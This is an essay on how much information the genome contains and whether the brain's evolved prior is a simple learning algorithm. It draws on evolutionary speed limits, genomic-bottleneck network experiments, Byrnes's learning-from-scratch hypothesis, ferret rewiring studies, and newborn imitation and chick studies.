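Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a useful variant of a gene. By the time every animal carries it, selection has singled out one possibility in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If the share of carriers can at most double each generation, this takes at least ten generations, or one generation per bit. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived this limit in 1961. He also linked it to J. B. S. Haldane's earlier calculation of how many deaths it takes to spread a variant through a population. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, Haldane's "cost of natural selection" is exactly the information gained.

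Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 2 bits for eight. This limit covers all the species' traits combined. Worden allots the brain a tenth of a bit per generation for 100 million generations and concludes that no animal's brain design can contain much more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. This is a sixth of Yudkowsky's figure.

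The physicist David MacKay had meanwhile found a much higher limit for animals that reproduce sexually. In his model, each of the genome's G positions is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, each child gets a random mixture of its parents' positions, so the children's fitness varies by an amount on the order of √G. Removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount, and the next round of mixing restores the variation. For a genome of 10^8 bits, the gain is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

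Worden thinks the model is irrelevant to real animals because it assumes that the benefits of good positions simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions fails if any of its enzymes fails, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. His example is a new organ that takes 40 bits to specify. The chance of getting all 40 right at random is about one in 10^12. Suppose instead that the organ can evolve in ten stages of four bits, and each stage raises fitness by 2 percent. Each stage then needs about 130 generations to spread, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations to evolve, an average of 0.03 bits per generation.

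Hledík and colleagues explain why the limits differ so much. They measure information by how repeatable evolution is. If selection fixes particular letters at n sites, so that a rerun under the same conditions would produce them again, the genome has gained 2n bits. They then prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is now the size of the population, and k is 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents and 1 if reproduction is asexual. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequal fitness is. To calculate it, divide each individual's fitness by the average to get w, and then average w × log2(w) over the population. The population size matters because selection in effect draws kN parents each generation, and each draw can carry up to C bits about which genes are fitter.

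For example, suppose that in a population of 10,000 sexually reproducing animals, half die without offspring and the other half have twice the average number. The first half contributes nothing to C, so C = ½ × 2 × log2(2) = 1 bit. The limit is therefore 2 × 10,000 × 1 = 20,000 bits per generation, whereas Kimura's limit for the same amount of selection is 1 bit.

A population can approach the higher limit only if selection on each gene is weak. When a single gene determines which individuals survive, nearly all the draws carry the same information, and the gain can fall to one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection on many genes is realistic, since genetic studies find that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden got such strict limits because their calculations left out chance.

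Worden's objection still applies to any mechanism that is useless until several parts are in place. But 10 million bits looks far too low as a limit for the whole brain. Filling the entire genome with information in 100 million generations would take only 62 bits per generation. This calculation doesn't show how fast brains actually gained information, but a lack of time doesn't seem to have kept the genome's contents small.

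Maintaining information can also have a low cost. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes under weak selection maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Strong selection maintains far less information per unit of cost. Under either kind of selection, the cost continues after the information has stopped growing.

### Why length says little about search

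In Hinton and Nowlan's model, a blind search for 20 bits took about a million tries. The cost of blindness grows very fast with length. Suppose that some useful instruction is one particular string of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen letters of text:

- If only the complete string has any effect, the search is blind and takes about 2^100 tries, or 10^30.
- If fitness rises whenever a block of ten bits is complete, each block takes about 1,000 tries and the whole string about 10,000.
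- If every correct bit raises fitness, the search can flip one random bit at a time and keep the improvements. Starting from a string that is half right, it needs about 450 tries.

Evolution is slower than these idealised searches because, as Yudkowsky points out, even a good mutation needs hundreds or thousands of generations to spread. But all three searches end with the same 100 bits, so a small genome isn't evidence that its contents were easy to find.

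The huge amount of computation in evolution's search doesn't show that the resulting prior is rich, because a blind search of 10^30 tries produces only 100 bits. Much of evolution's selection may also have gone into preserving old information rather than adding new information. To know how hard the human brain's design was to find, we would need to know whether each step toward it was useful.

### Zador's argument that most behaviour is innate

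Zador's case for innate behaviour begins with how little time young animals have to learn. He mentions a network that trained on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs about images. A child asking one question per second would need almost four months without sleep to ask that many. Children could learn from unlabelled experience instead, but many animals function well after a day or less, and Zador doubts that any learning algorithm is that fast. He concludes that most of what animals do is already in place at birth.

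Selection would often favour innate ability over learning. Suppose one species is born with 98 percent of its adult ability, and a competitor is born with 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. If they end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is more useful when the environment changes faster than genes can evolve. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

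Zador adds that having to store behaviour as wiring rules may be an advantage. Machine learning researchers often restrict a network so that it can't memorise its training examples and has to find simpler patterns, which tend to work better on new examples. A small genome might restrict evolution in the same way, by favouring rules general enough to use in many parts of the brain. Zador's example is the cortex, where the areas that handle vision and hearing have quite similar wiring.

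The arithmetic shows that the genome must contain rules, but not whether they specify particular behaviours or a general way of learning, since a few megabytes could hold either. Determining whether behaviour is mostly innate requires experiments on animals. The large amount of junk DNA also complicates the claim that a small genome made the rules general. That claim is more plausible if the limit was the difficulty of maintaining information rather than the length of the DNA.

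### An artificial genomic bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether artificial networks could pass useful abilities through a bottleneck. A large network, the "p-network", performs the task, and a much smaller "g-network" plays the part of its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair of neurons generates all the weights. (In practice each layer of the large network had its own small network.)

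To find good small networks, the researchers first trained the large network briefly on its task. They then trained the small networks to reproduce the resulting weights, put the reproduced weights into the large network, and repeated the process, 500 times for the image tasks. In the final test, the large network classified new images using the weights that the small networks generated, with no further training.

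| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photos of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Guessing would get 10 percent right on either task. The digit network has 636,010 weights and biases, and 613 numbers were enough to generate a version that got 79 percent right. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, so the ability depended on how the weights were arranged. The shuffled network still learned unusually fast afterwards, which suggests that weights of suitable sizes help learning even without the right arrangement.

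The method also worked on tasks where a network learns from reward. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights kept nearly all its skill after 492-fold compression and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. Space Invaders gave similar results. With its 6,092-weight network compressed 4.9-fold, a simulated cheetah ran almost as well on its first attempt as it would have after full training.

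Results on new tasks were mixed. Weights compressed from the digit task made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower than a random start. The photo network did better at learning to read house numbers. Copying all its weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and generating them from the 92-fold smaller genome worked just as well. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version was better than a direct copy, reaching 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, presumably because they were specific to the original photos.

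The simulated cheetah provides the best evidence for Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours general solutions. Uncompressed networks often learned to make the cheetah tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. The compressed networks learned only conventional running. When the researchers raised gravity by 50 percent, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

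These experiments show that a small set of rules can specify a much larger network that works immediately, but they don't show how hard such rules are to find. The researchers trained the large network's weights on the task by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error, and then used the trained weights to improve the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on what they have learned. Natural selection works with far less feedback than this method. Finding the rules also still required the training data, because the knowledge in the small networks came from it.

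The compression is also far short of what a human brain would need. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of the researchers, puts the cortex at 280 terabytes, which implies a 400,000-fold compression that the technology "cannot yet match". The ratio might improve with size, since a network with a thousand times as many neurons needs labels only ten binary digits longer, but it is unknown whether a small genome could still generate useful weights at that scale. Ordinary networks are easy to compress anyway. Shuvaev and colleagues note that standard methods can remove 90 percent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

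The compressed networks learned no faster on their original tasks, which is the most important limitation for explaining human sample efficiency. On the photo task, a compressed network began with higher accuracy, but from there it followed the same learning curve as a randomly initialised network and reached the same level. People have an advantage even with skills their ancestors never needed, such as driving. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimising learning rules together with wiring, which would test more directly whether a small genome can provide that kind of advantage.

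## The case that the genome encodes a simple learning algorithm

The networks that Shuvaev and colleagues generated from small genomes were skilled from the start but learned no faster than random ones. In contrast, Steven Byrnes thinks most of the human brain starts with no skills but has a very good way of acquiring them. If he is right, the genome needs to store little knowledge about the world, and engineers need to find a learning algorithm, which could be quite short.

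### What is innate on this view

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes compares the parts of the brain that learn from scratch (the cortex, striatum and cerebellum) to memory, which is useful to an animal only once it has something to recall.

Even in these parts of the brain, Byrnes counts four things as innate:

- Learning rules, which determine how connections change.
- Inference rules, which determine what signals a region sends out now, given its inputs and what it has learned so far.
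- Large-scale wiring between regions, and to the senses and muscles.
- Hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the speed of learning, which can differ between regions, change with age, or respond to chemical signals.

So the cortex isn't a blank slate. A learner can have a strong prior, whether evolved or designed, before it has learned anything. Convolutional networks, a standard tool for recognising images, are an example. Their wiring makes them detect small local patterns and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Their weights start out random, so at first they recognise nothing, but they learn about images much more easily than networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

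Byrnes denies that the cortex has any useful skills before it has learned anything. He therefore rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining", and with it Griffiths's comparison, because a pretrained network's weights already encode such skills. But he doesn't claim that behaviour comes mainly from the environment. A bird might be born able to judge a good song but not to sing one, and then learn by trial and error to produce what it likes. Most people would call that song innate, although part of the bird's brain had to learn it. In his view, useful behaviour that involves no learning has to come from outside the cortex, mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

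It is hard to say when learning starts. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before birth, and Byrnes suggests that the cortex may learn from them as it does from sight. One reader of his post asked whether the brain counts as initialised when the first synapses form, at birth, or after college. Byrnes replied that the question is whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning algorithm that starts from scratch. This clarifies the hypothesis but doesn't make it easier to test, since nobody has written the program.

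### One algorithm for the whole cortex

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, works in much the same way. He wrote that there is nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex or sensory about the sensory cortex (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). Some of his evidence came from the area that handles touch. An electrode pushed straight down through this area meets neurons at every depth that respond to the same patch of skin and the same kind of touch (Mountcastle 1988, *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex*). An electrode moving sideways reaches a different group of neurons every 200 to 500 micrometres. Mountcastle took these groups, known as columns, to be copies of one module.

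Byrnes infers from the cortex's uniformity that it learns from scratch. If all areas of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm, Byrnes can't see how they could do different jobs except by learning from different inputs and training signals. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are a working example of this in AI, since they can also learn to produce images, music or robot movements.

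Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that systems that write, draw and play games all learn mainly by comparing their output with a target and making small corrections, and that much of the ingenuity in building them went into constructing suitable targets. But Rothschild adds that their success also depends on their architectures, and that they train on vastly more data than any person encounters. AI has shown that one way of learning can produce very different abilities, but not that it can do so with the amount of data a child gets.

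The anatomical evidence is mixed. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, a review of detailed wiring maps, finds many similarities between the small-scale circuits of different cortical areas and describes them as strong support for a repeated circuit. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that the standard diagram of this circuit comes from the primary visual cortex, which has unusually densely packed cells and unusually distinct layers. They think areas built so differently are unlikely to all have the same connections. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise describes the cortex as a family of related architectures that differ by region.

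Byrnes also expects architecture to vary, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. He claims that someone who really understood one area of the neocortex would be well on the way to understanding all the others, though nobody yet understands even one area that well. He has even less evidence for the striatum, mainly that the same type of neuron seems to occur throughout it.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

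In the most famous experiments on this question, researchers in Mriganka Sur's laboratory removed the normal inputs to newborn ferrets' auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving signals from the eyes.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared four of these animals with three normal ones and found that visual input had reshaped much of the local circuitry in auditory cortex, though differences from visual cortex remained. In normal visual cortex, neurons that prefer edges at the same angle lie close together, and the preferred angle changes around certain points like the blades of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex developed such a map, and its neurons were as sharply tuned to angle as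 those in visual cortex, but it had only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. Its sideways connections formed about 12 patches around each injection of tracer dye, as in visual cortex, whereas normal auditory cortex has about four. However, the patches were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex.

A second experiment tested what the ferrets experienced. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the animals to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound. When a light then reached only the rewired side, the ferrets went left, as if they had seen it rather than heard it. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex removed this ability but not the response to sound, while damaging the normal visual pathway made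 little difference.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but not the usual interpretation, that cortex can take on an entirely new function. Detecting a light doesn't require a map of edge angles, and the auditory and visual areas are built alike to begin with. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. (The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than with normal vision, so it supported more than detection.)

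Their alternative explanation, which Sur's group had also suggested, is that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get. But this is a limited form of cortical uniformity. The ferret experiments are good evidence that hearing and vision share an algorithm, but much weaker evidence that language and planning use it too. They also don't show that the cortex learns from scratch, because an innate circuit that could process any sensory input might produce similar results.

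### Recovery after early damage

Byrnes also cites infants who sometimes recover fully from brain damage, which suggests that much of the cortex's detailed structure isn't essential. Makin and Krakauer stress that recovery often fails. Most children who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception. Some children with damage to the left hemisphere, which usually dominates language, go on to speak normally using the matching areas on the right. But those areas already respond to language in healthy people, though less strongly, and early damage to the right hemisphere can also impair language.

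This looks more like a near-duplicate area taking over than like arbitrary cortex learning a new function. Still, poor recovery doesn't rule out a general learning algorithm, because a large stroke also destroys long-range connections, and cortex that has lost its inputs can't relearn much.

Braille reading in blind people is a natural version of the ferret experiment, because reading with their fingertips activates their visual cortex. In one study, magnetic pulses over this area doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer doubt that the area has started processing touch. The pulses can affect other regions too. Pulses over the visual cortex also disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if both areas were processing touch.

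### Maps that come before experience

The cortex has many distinct areas, which seems at odds with the idea that it runs one algorithm. A widely used map by Glasser and colleagues (2016), described in *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, divides each hemisphere into 180 areas, 97 of them new. Its borders follow sharp changes in the cortex's thickness, myelin, connections and activity, averaged over 210 young adults. Because those adults had decades of experience, the map can't separate what the genome specified from what learning added.

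Evidence from before birth is more useful here because the fetus has not yet seen anything. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* reports a sharp border between the primary and secondary visual areas by the 20th week of pregnancy, when the two still look anatomically identical. In each of four pairs of neuron types, one type gives way to the other at the border, and the types specific to the primary area occur nowhere else in the cortex. Visual experience can't have created this border.

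Input later adjusts such borders. *Bilateral enucleation alters gene expression and intraneocortical connections in the mouse* describes mice that lost both eyes at birth. Ten days later, gene activity and connections had changed, but only at the border between the visual and touch areas. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, also find that an area's identity depends on its inputs.

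Human newborns already have distinct areas over about 90 percent of the cortical surface, according to *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth*. But one baby's map almost never fit another baby's brain better than chance, so people aren't born with identical, finely detailed maps. The differences could have come from the babies' genomes, their growth or their experience in the womb.

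Cortical areas also differ in their cells. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* covers more than three million cells from nine regions of the human cortex. The machinery that controls calcium in neurons varies from the front of the brain to the back, and the components of several receptor families differ between sensory areas and areas that combine the senses. Calcium helps determine whether a connection strengthens or weakens, so these differences could reflect either different settings of one learning rule or different rules.

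Listing 180 areas and their connections would take up little of the genome. A table recording whether each area sends connections to each of the others has 180 × 179 = 32,220 yes-or-no entries, or about 4 kilobytes. Another 20 settings per area at 8 bits each would add 3.6 kilobytes. Building the areas takes more instructions than listing them, but even Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes leaves plenty of room. A detailed map of areas is therefore compatible with a short prior, and Byrnes's hypothesis allows for it.

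The hypothesis would be hard to defend if the cortex did something useful before it had anything to learn from. A reader of Byrnes's post points out that animals raised with their eyelids sewn shut still have neurons tuned to the angles of edges, and can find their way around almost as soon as their eyes open. Byrnes can answer that the cortex may have trained on retinal waves, and that the brainstem may be doing the navigating. But Sharma and colleagues note that columns of cells serving one eye or the other can form even when input from the retina is missing from an early stage. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because orderly wiring isn't necessarily useful output. It does show that architecture can be hard to distinguish from knowledge about the world, since an edge detector that grows without input could count as either.

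### Wiring that is random on purpose

Byrnes emphasizes pattern separation, in which many tiny neurons called granule cells mix a smaller number of incoming signals in many combinations, so that similar inputs activate different cells. The next layer then learns which of those cells are useful. The human cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of the brain's neurons. Granule cells are also found in the hippocampus and in the main input layer of many cortical areas, and fruit flies have an equivalent in a structure called the mushroom body.

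If the exact mixture is random, a given granule cell carries a different signal in each animal, so genes can't specify in advance what the next layer should do with it, and that layer has to learn. Natural selection couldn't remove the need for this learning by storing better starting weights.

The best evidence that the mixture is random is that genetically identical flies have different connections in the mushroom body. For people, Byrnes relies partly on the size of the genome. Storing even one bit per granule cell would take about 6 gigabytes, eight times the genome's capacity. However, a short rule could still produce a nonrandom pattern.

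The argument is weaker for the cortex. The same reader objects that neighbouring cells in the cortex's input layer tend to respond to similar things, so it hardly matters which of them a neuron connects to, and evolution could give the next layer some useful structure in advance. Connections between these layers aren't random in mature animals, though learning might explain that. So the argument works best for the cerebellum, which Byrnes considers optional for AGI because people can live independently and hold down a job without one.

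### The rocket-engineering argument

People can learn to design rockets, although their ancestors on the savannah never did. Byrnes argues that the learning algorithm behind this ability can rely only on assumptions that hold for rockets as well as for the ancestral environment: patterns tend to recur, things often consist of other things, and patterns tend to be local in space and time. He finds it hard to imagine how an algorithm that relies only on such general assumptions could be enormously complicated.

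The first step of the argument is convincing. People learn faster than machines even in fields where they have no specific instincts, so at least part of their advantage must come from something general.

The second step is less secure, because there could be many general assumptions, each hard to implement. Priors about objects, forces and tools may have evolved for stones and spears, but they also apply to rockets. Byrnes allows for something like this when he says that learning rocket engineering resembles learning toolmaking if you describe both abstractly enough. Rocket engineers also need years of study and textbooks built on centuries of other people's work, whereas children learn to talk without formal lessons. More specific priors could still partly explain how quickly children learn language.

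Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker defend a very different view, called evolved modularity. They see the mind as something like a Swiss army knife, with many special-purpose mechanisms that each evolved to solve a particular problem. Natural selection makes this view somewhat plausible. Edges have been around for as long as eyes have, so an animal born with edge detectors has a head start on one that must learn them. Animals also have a lot to learn in little time, so they might need that head start.

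Critics of neural networks used to make a stronger claim. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were principled reasons why such networks couldn't explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Networks now write poetry and solve olympiad mathematics, which largely refutes the claim about structured thinking. Their success is weaker evidence against the claim about learning from a single example, because they needed so much training first.

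Byrnes is enthusiastic about evolutionary psychology and accepts that people have many specific instincts, but he locates them in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the cortex also contains modules with innate content. Jacob Cannell argued for an earlier version of Byrnes's position in 2015, describing the brain as a "universal learning machine" and contrasting this with evolved modularity.

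### Engineers in place of evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that if the evolved prior is mainly a learning algorithm, nobody will have to repeat evolution's search. He rejects the analogy in which an automated outer loop does the real design work and produces a learner whose workings its programmers don't understand. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the source code of a machine learning project, evolution to the engineers who wrote the code, a human lifetime to a training run, and an adult to the trained model.

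Part of Byrnes's case is historical. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but didn't use evolutionary search to design their aeroplane, and people invented the standard learning algorithms themselves. His explanation is that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. A learning algorithm is less suited to automated search because it can take weeks to run and relies on a few general principles.

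Byrnes's best argument is probably that each trial takes so long. To evaluate a new learning algorithm, the outer loop has to let it learn for a while, and Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months to build up common sense. At one trial a month, ten years would yield 120 results. If each trial reveals only whether the algorithm is better or worse, that is at most 120 bits, which is enough to tune some settings but probably not to design a learner from nothing. Engineers learn much more from each trial because they can look inside the algorithm, work out what went wrong and test the explanation on something smaller. The calculation assumes that the outer loop has no quick test that predicts how well an algorithm will do in the long run, and automated search would look much better if it had one.

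The argument removes the need for 10^41 FLOP only if people can find the algorithm.

### From simple to cheap to find

A short algorithm can still be hard to find, and whether anyone finds it depends on how good their clues are. Byrnes expects the brain itself to be an important clue, since researchers who need complicated details of its wiring can "crib the answers" from neuroscience.

Neuroscientists have been trying to do that for decades. Ten years after proposing that the neocortex works in one way throughout, Mountcastle wrote that nobody could precisely define what any small area of it does. Researchers have since produced a standard circuit diagram based on recordings from cat visual cortex, but it describes wiring rather than an algorithm, and *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* still lists open questions about how well it carries over between species.

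O'Reilly (2026) thinks the brain's learning rule has been found. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly argues that the neocortex approximates backpropagation, the method AI systems use to work out how much each connection contributed to an error. On this account, the neocortex makes a prediction and then receives the actual outcome within about a fifth of a second. Connections strengthen if activity rises between the prediction and the outcome, and weaken if it falls.

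O'Reilly describes an experiment in which Jang and colleagues (2026) stimulated pairs of connected neurons for 200 milliseconds at a time. Raising the rate from 25 to 50 pulses a second halfway through strengthened the connection, and lowering it from 50 to 25 weakened it. A steady rate of 25 or 50 had no lasting effect. The result at a steady 50 is hard to reconcile with the traditional view that connections strengthen when both neurons are very active, because that condition involved the most activity. The experiment used brain tissue outside the body, so it supports the proposed rule but doesn't show that a living brain learns this way. O'Reilly calls his conclusion "deliberately provocative".

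Byrnes and O'Reilly agree that the cortex learns from scratch but disagree about how it learns. Byrnes is more doubtful that neurons can pass errors back through many layers, and he suggests that pattern separation may have evolved partly to avoid the need for this.

If O'Reilly is right, the basic learning rule would be simple, and people would have found it long ago. AI systems already use backpropagation, and in 1996 O'Reilly derived a version that brains could use. But machines still need far more data than people do, so the missing part of the evolved prior would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in the wiring, the training signals or the schedule.

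If the main algorithm is still undiscovered, decades of failure to find it are some evidence that it is hard to find, but it is unclear how strong that evidence is. Transformers are simple enough for a student to program, yet nobody had invented them by 2015. Byrnes thinks it could take five years or a hundred to understand these parts of the brain well enough to build AGI.

Engineers can find the components of the brain's algorithm one at a time if each improves learning on its own. But if several have to be in place before any of them helps, a researcher who has half of them gets no sign of being close, like the organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

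Byrnes suggests that some of the cortex's complexity is unnecessary for AGI because it might "just help speed up learning a bit". Engineers who only want AGI and have plenty of data can leave those parts out, but a machine that learns from as little data as a person does may need them, and nobody knows how many there are.

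## What animals and infants know before they learn

If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a newborn animal does without learning must come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Many developmental psychologists think babies are born with some knowledge of objects, numbers and people, and that this knowledge speeds up later learning. If so, engineers who wanted to give a machine the same head start would need to work out what babies know at birth, as well as build a good learning algorithm.

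### Three tests and a baby's tongue

When an infant seems to do something clever, Byrnes suggests asking whether the behaviour is real, whether the infant could have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. Learning is hard to rule out, because a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds and even a newborn may have learned something in the womb.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate. If an adult sticks out their tongue at a newborn, the baby sometimes does the same. Newborns have never seen their own faces, so real imitation would suggest an innate link between the sight of another person's tongue and the movement of their own. The rival explanation is that babies explore with their mouths when something interests them, which would also explain why they stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

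An early review of newborn imitation by Moshe Anisfeld, described in *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, found an effect in 12 of 23 tests of tongue protrusion but in only 3 of 16 tests of mouth opening. In all 11 failed tongue tests, the adult demonstrated the gesture for less than 40 seconds, while every test with more than 60 seconds of demonstration succeeded. Babies may need time to imitate, or they may get more excited the longer an adult performs.

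Later researchers disagree even about the same babies. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested babies at four ages and found them just as likely to respond with a different gesture as with the matching one. Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the babies did imitate tongue protrusion. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) dismisses the reanalysis as statistically liberal and devised after the fact. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that 42 newborns also copied finger gestures and a head tilt, which mouth exploration can't explain.

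Davis, Redshaw and colleagues pooled 336 results from 26 articles in *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (2021). All seven had worked on the 2016 study that found no imitation in newborns, but the pooled results favoured imitation, with an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The results varied widely, and none of 13 differences in method explained why, though results did differ by research group. Perhaps some groups use an unidentified technique or analyse their data more flexibly.

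If newborns do imitate, researchers still need to establish which part of the brain is responsible. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. They think researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. If the brainstem also produces imitation, it would be an impressive innate skill, but Byrnes's hypothesis would allow it.

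### Raising chicks in controlled worlds

Experiments on human babies can rarely rule out learning. Most newborns have had several hours of visual experience before anyone tests them, and it would be unethical to raise a baby without letting it see faces. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so researchers can hatch them in darkness and then choose everything they see. This method, called controlled rearing, often uses imprinting, a chick's tendency to become attached to an object it sees early in life and stay close to it.

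Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks that had never seen anything before. Each chick chose between two animations of 13 moving dots, one at each end of a runway. Chicks preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen to dots that moved at random or turned together like a rigid object. But they liked a walking cat just as much as a hen. They also liked a scrambled hen, in which every dot kept its own movement but was in the wrong place. The chicks seem to respond to the way vertebrates in general move, with some points on the body staying a fixed distance apart while others don't.

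Chicks' preference for faces is similarly crude. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) showed newly hatched chicks and human newborns the same two images, a human face and a patch of visual noise with matching colours and equally fine detail. The chicks approached the face, and the babies looked at it for longer. A leading theory is that this preference comes from a mechanism outside the cortex that responds to three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. A separate learning system then picks out individuals. According to Zador, monkeys raised without seeing faces also prefer them at first sight.

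Such a template could be very short, since choosing a position for each of three blobs on a 10-by-10 grid takes about 20 bits. It is useful because it directs the animal's attention. A chick that attends to heads and walking bodies will usually be attending to its mother, and it can then learn to recognize her through imprinting. In this respect the template is more like an innate reward than a fact about the world. Evolved preferences of this kind are also often weak and short-lived. Elisabetta Versace, quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026), says this reduces false alarms and lets young animals benefit from several cues at once.

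Other experiments suggest more abstract abilities. *How newborn chicks are helping to settle a centuries old debate*, in The Conversation, describes one in which chicks touched either smooth or bumpy objects before they had seen anything. When they then saw a smooth cube and a bumpy one, the chicks that had touched smooth objects approached the smooth cube much more than the others did. They had had no chance to learn what the texture they had touched looked like.

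Chicks also seem to notice number without any training. In *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024) showed flashing dots to chicks with no previous visual experience. The number of dots either stayed the same or changed by a factor of three. The chicks told the displays apart even though the researchers randomly varied the dots' size, density and total outline so that these couldn't indicate the number.

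In this experiment, brain activity differed between constant and changing numbers in several areas of the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. Byrnes expects the pallium to be useless before it learns, so this result is a problem for his hypothesis. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because an area can be active without guiding behaviour, but the hypothesis explains number less easily than it explains faces.

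Number is easy to confuse with other properties, however, such as area. In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks* (Loconsole, Tedaldi and Regolin, 2026), 35 chicks lived with seven red balls for a day and then chose between five balls and nine. Over six minutes, they spent about one minute longer near the nine. But the nine balls also covered a larger area, and the researchers didn't strictly control for this. Another 35 chicks first watched even-numbered sets of shapes for an hour and then spent 55 seconds longer near five shapes than near nine. The researchers think five looked unusual because it can't be divided into equal groups. This preference looks more like a sense of visual balance than knowledge of number.

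### Core knowledge and the vanishing object

The best-known theory of what infants know at birth is the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge. It holds that infants are born with several separate systems of knowledge, each about one subject, such as objects, places, number or other agents. The object system, for example, represents objects as holding together and moving along continuous paths. According to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), theories like this assume that a newborn's visual experience is too sparse and noisy to learn from without rich innate structure.

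Object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when out of sight, is a standard example. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that it appears at eight or nine months, because younger infants don't search for hidden objects. Later experiments with easier tasks found signs of it in the first few months, which still leaves enough time for infants to have learned it.

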